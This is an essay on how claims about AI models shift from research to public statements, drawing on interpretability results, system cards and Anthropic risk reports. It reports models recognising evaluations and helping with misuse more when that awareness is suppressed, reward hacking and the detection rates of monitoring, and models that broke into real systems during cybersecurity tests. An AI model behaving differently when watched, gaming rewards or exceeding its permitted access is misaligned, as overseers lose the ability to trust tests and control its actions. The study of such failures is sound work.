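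The near-zero rate of blackmail is also less reassuring than it looks. According to the activation oracle, the model often still recognised the blackmail scenario as a test after the suppression, even though it almost never wrote so. Suppression therefore did not make the model believe the scenario was real. But the oracle may overstate the model's awareness. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested it. With that many tokens, even a low rate of false alarms per token would cause many responses to be wrongly counted as aware. The same problem arises when researchers try many layers. Running the oracle on ordinary conversations would show how often this happens.

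There are more detailed figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of its system card, reports internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. By individual turns, the figures were:

| Evidence of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
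| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only what the model wrote would have caught about one in 23 of the turns with clear internal signs. But the internal method seems to have missed a lot too. The model wrote about being tested in 1.1% of turns, and the method clearly detected it in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of turns). If the method is no better at detecting awareness that the model doesn't write about, the true rate could be well above 29%. Anthropic considers the measured rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations, but that conclusion depends on how much the method misses.

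The same site's *Section 4a* reports that Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of alignment tests before making Mythos Preview available inside the company, and that these did not catch the most concerning behaviours. The tests may have missed these behaviours because a day of testing covers few situations, rather than because the model recognised that it was being tested.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5, released the same month, showed hidden signs of being aware that it was being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to cheat. This awareness affected how the model presented its work,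 for example by adding hedges, rather than the code itself. These effects are narrower than a general switch between good and bad behaviour.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's September report on those incidents describes models that had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and broke into real systems. In the equation, $r_{rec}$ may sometimes be higher than $r_{not}$, and a model can also mistake a real situation for a test.

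For Opus 4.6, the evidence supports this wording: "The model rarely misbehaved in our tests. It helped with misuse more often when we suppressed one internal direction associated with being tested, and we do not know whether the same difference appears in real use." Anthropic needs evidence from real use to remove the last clause. It has looked at transcripts from outside customers who had opted in to a pilot, but describes that analysis as exploratory.

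## How can a claim stay the same from research paper to public statement?

The sentence about Claude Opus 4.6 and misuse is accurate partly because it includes what remains unknown about real use. A journalist with room for one line might shorten it to "Claude behaves worse when it isn't being tested". As a finding passes from a paper to a blog post, a news story or a government submission, each writer tends to have less space than the last and to know less about the experiment. Each has to change the wording, but the claim stays the same if they keep its scope and strength.

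### Planned rhymes in a blog post

Anthropic published its 2025 study of rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku along with a blog post for general readers. The post lists three main findings. Two have hedges: Claude "sometimes" thinks in a way that is shared between languages, and "on occasion" makes up an argument to agree with a user. The third, about rhyming, has no hedge. The table compares the post's wording with the evidence.

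| Wording in the post | Evidence in the paper | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead" | Features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems examined | "In some couplets" became "will", and the end of a line became anything Claude says |
| Models "may think on much longer horizons" than one word | Experiments on one model | One model became "models", although "may" presents this as a possibility |
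| Injecting "green" demonstrates "adaptive flexibility" | The injected word ended the line 70% of the time in 25 poems | The failures disappeared |

"Many words ahead" also somewhat overstates the distance, since six words come between the line break and "rabbit" in the post's main example. The post names Claude 3.5 Haiku near the beginning but then mostly refers to "Claude", a name that now covers many later models.

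Before the detailed examples in its post, Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools. Readers can't tell from these caveats that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems. The first caveat also matters for another result in the post, where Claude appeared to make up a calculation. The researchers found no internal evidence that Claude had done the calculation, but this is weak evidence that it hadn't, because the method misses much of what the model computes.

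Like the post, the paper's introduction broadens the claim. It describes the model as identifying possible rhymes before it begins each line, but does not mention that this was visible in only some poems.

The word "plan" can also mislead non-specialists. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises researchers who talk to journalists to explain such words or replace them with ones that don't suggest human thought. Specialists have used "learn" and "predict" for decades without implying that a program understands anything, but other people may assume that it does. Wilson also advises tolerating everyday shorthand and explaining its limits. A researcher could therefore let a journalist write "plans its rhymes", but should add that this means the model has a possible rhyme active before it starts the line.

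### "Recent advancements have resolved this issue"

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a much bigger leap in a passage it sent to the US president in 2023 and later to the UK Parliament. It wrote that advocates of AI safety guidelines often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, quotes the passage.

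The British version went to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm also argues that open-source models free academics from commercial restrictions, and that overbearing regulation could make the West lose its technological lead over China. If researchers could already see how models reach their conclusions, there would be one less reason to regulate the models.

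The passage does not name the advancements. The most likely candidate is a paper Anthropic published in October 2023, though there is no proof that a16z relied on it. The paper used a sparse autoencoder to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret.

Even if it did, the paper supports only a claim like "we can interpret many features of this tiny model". To get from that claim to a16z's version, a writer would have to replace a one-layer model with AI in general, readable features with the logic behind a model's conclusions, and progress with a solution. The claim about integrity requires another step, because people could understand a model completely and find that it was unsafe.

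Researchers objected strongly. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said almost anyone in machine learning research should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, but later acknowledged when questioned that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor the signatories have corrected the record with either government. In September 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including Nanda and several Anthropic researchers, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a title that contradicts the statement's use of "resolved".

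### How common is exaggeration?

The a16z passage is an extreme case, but larger studies suggest that milder exaggeration is common and often begins before journalists are involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed. Of the releases, 40% contained exaggerated advice and 33% contained exaggerated causal claims. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so it does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

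Ordinary fact-checking can miss this kind of change. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Wright (2022) argues that labelling scientific claims true or false does not capture the subtle changes common in science journalism. Wright suggests finding two texts that discuss the same information and measuring how the information changes between them. "Claude plans ahead" might pass a fact-check because it is true of some couplets, but comparing it with the paper would show how much broader the claim had become.

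Language models now write many summaries of research, and they can exaggerate too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Typically, a result about the patients in a study became a statement about patients in general. Three of the models overgeneralised in this way in 26% to 73% of their summaries, even when prompted for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Newer models may do better or worse, so anyone who uses one to summarise a claim should compare the summary with the original.

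AI researchers also generalise in their own abstracts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about "AI" as a category, although the experiments tested particular models. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication, though that figure does not include the statistical correction applied to the 52.5%.

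This audit measured how broadly the papers state their conclusions, while the earlier audits of interpretability papers checked causal wording and assumptions. A paper could pass one check and fail the other. For example, "patching changes how AI models rhyme" describes an intervention correctly but doesn't name the model. Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not shown any particular conclusion to be wrong, since a result from one model may hold for others.

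### Claims that are too pessimistic

An overly broad claim can understate what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor give the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, without reasoning or tools. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads the story learns nothing about the models that patients now use, but may think the finding applies to those models.

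This worry is realistic because academic papers often report tests of outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers do not state when the tests were run, so many of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

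In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman warned that researchers who wanted to counter hype were overstating the failures of language technology, partly by citing failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. This can mislead people as much as hype does, and leave them less prepared for the harm that more capable systems might cause.

People can make the same mistake with internal evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a counterexample to the claim that "language models produce one word at a time, so they can't plan." Searches for rhyme plans in four small models found none, but that doesn't justify saying that language models in general improvise their rhymes.

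Critics of overclaiming can make this mistake too. Yudkowsky and Soares give a flat "No" to the question of whether experts understand what is going on inside AIs. That is a fair summary for large language models as a whole, but researchers can explain a good deal of how some very small networks work. They also write that interpretability has achieved less than one-thousandth of the understanding that IBM's engineers had of their chess computer Deep Blue, though they admit that they did not calculate this figure.

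### Where does internal evidence fit in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack". The evidence is facts such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by breaking the claim into smaller ones that are easier to test.

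In traditional engineering, a system has a specification and behaves predictably, so its safety case can stay much the same until the design changes. AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and a company that builds on another developer's model may not control when that model changes. An AI safety case therefore has to identify the model version it covers, and someone has to keep the case up to date.

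Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including test results, data from real use, formal methods and mechanistic evidence. They also write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms. This is too sweeping, since strictly it would rule out any mechanistic evidence for large models, and researchers have already used patching to find part of how Gemma-3-27B chooses a rhyme. However, a complete mechanistic safety case for such a model is far out of reach.

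For now, internal evidence usually supports one step in a larger argument. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a risk report, but it contains an argument with the same parts as a formal safety case. Anthropic claims there is a low risk that the model's awareness of being tested undermines the company's conclusions about the model's alignment.

The main evidence comes from monitoring the model's use inside Anthropic. Because this is real work, the results do not depend on whether the model would behave differently outside a test. But ordinary work rarely includes extreme or hostile situations, so Anthropic relies on its audits for those. As it did with Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated some of its tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. This again modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects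 on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably reveal misalignment that the model hides when it suspects it is being tested. It also did not use the method in its most realistic audits. If the method did not work, the evidence from ordinary use would still stand, but Anthropic would have much less reason to trust its conclusions about extreme situations. Readers can see from this argument which conclusions depend on the internal evidence, but they could not tell from the phrase "low risk" alone.

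### A correction that stopped halfway

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April and a revised version three days later. The revised version has a list of changes at the front. The table gives the main changes in paraphrase.

| Subject | 7 April | 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the monitoring used in training | Anthropic tested its monitoring on a diverse set of examples | Anthropic tested a key component of its monitoring on a set of examples |
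| Prospects for reducing risk | There is an achievable path to keeping risks low | At least for the failures found in this model, there is an achievable path to significant improvement |
| Barriers to faster progress on safety | Anthropic sees no fundamental ones | Anthropic sees no fundamental ones at current and near-future capability levels |
| Tests of whether the model can keep secrets | Even one of the more realistic tests is an imperfect substitute for the real risks | The tests in general are imperfect substitutes |

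The monitoring is meant to catch problems such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly. In both versions, Anthropic reports that about 90% of the tested reward hacks were detected often enough to count as a severe issue, and concludes that its monitoring gives strong but imperfect visibility into reward hacks. Anthropic corrected its description of what it had tested, but its conclusion is still about the whole system.

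That conclusion may be right, but it needs an argument about how the parts work together. Suppose one component catches 90% of reward hacks. The whole system could catch more or less than that, depending on what a second component does. If the second component has to confirm every alarm and wrongly dismisses 20% of the real ones, the system catches $0.9\times0.8=72\%$. If it instead looks for hacks separately and catches half of those the first one misses, the system catches $0.9+0.1\times0.5=95\%$.

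Anthropic says it changed its statement about its prospects for reducing risk to clarify which risks it meant. But the claim also became weaker, since "significant improvement" might not be enough to keep risks low. The change to the secret-keeping tests instead broadened a caveat about one test to cover all of them.

Publishing a dated list of changes was good practice, because it lets readers see that the wording changed and compare the versions. But the list does not reach people who have already quoted the first version. To correct those quotations, someone has to keep track of where the claim has been quoted.

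### A claim record for the rhyme result

A claim record is a written entry that fixes a claim's wording, scope, evidence and known exceptions. The example below uses the published results on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | In some couplets, features for a rhyme word at the line break influence how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes and ends the next line. |
| Version | Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Anthropic studied it in 2025. No other Claude model. |
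| Inputs | Rhyming couplets: a few for tracing and suppression, and 25 chosen at random for injection. |
| Evidence | Suppressing the features changed the last word and some of the words before it. Injecting features for another word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. |
| Controls | In the suppression test, the last word changed only when the team intervened at the line break. The paper does not give the strength of the intervention. |
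| Exceptions | The team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. About 30% of injections failed. |
| Documents that repeat it | The paper and Anthropic's blog post, whose wording is broader than this record. |
| Triggers for revision | A patching test on this model finds no effect at the line break, someone finds an error in the features, or a writer wants to apply the claim to another model or task. |

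The last field should name events that someone could notice. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic writes that alignment is very sensitive to fine-tuning details and gives a broad trigger of this kind. It says it will probably repeat its analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change its overall risk assessment.

Anyone who wants to use the finding can write a sentence from the record, then check whether that sentence could be false even if everything in the record is true. If it could, the sentence claims too much. "Claude plans what it will say" claims too much, because the record could be correct even if Claude never planned anything except rhymes.

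A paper needs the most detail:

> "In some couplets, features for a possible rhyme are active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break. Injecting features for a different word there made the next line end with that word 70% of the time in a random sample of 25 poems."

The readers of a system card want to know what the finding means for safety. The sentence for them can leave out the method, but should discourage them from assuming that the model also makes plans in other tasks:

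> "When writing rhyming couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes has a possible rhyme active before it starts the line, and this influences what it writes. The experiments covered only poetry."

A newspaper may have room for one sentence:

> "When the AI model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes has a rhyme in mind before it starts the second line."

Wilson would tolerate "in mind" as shorthand if the rest of the article explained it. The sentence has no numbers, but it keeps the model's name, the kind of text and the word "sometimes", and removing any of these three would change the claim.

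The same question applies to sentences that understate the result. For example, "Claude 3.5 Haiku never looks beyond the next word" contradicts the record, so nobody should write it either.

Records take time, and researchers can fill them in badly. A record that says "tested on diverse inputs" would have allowed the original wording of Anthropic's monitoring test. Researchers should therefore record what they actually tested, including the version and settings. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details in evaluations of language models. They found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. When a paper omits that detail, later writers can't add it back to the claim.

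### What does the law require?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

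SB 53 covers only some claims developers make about their models. A false statement about how well a company monitors a model for catastrophic risks could violate it, but an exaggerated statement about rhyming almost certainly would not. The law does not require developers to support their statements with evidence about a model's internals or to keep anything like a claim record, although a good record could help a company show that it had reasonable grounds for what it wrote.

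Federal consumer law covers more subjects. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

Neither law would likely cover a statement like a16z's, because the firm does not develop frontier models and was addressing governments rather than consumers.
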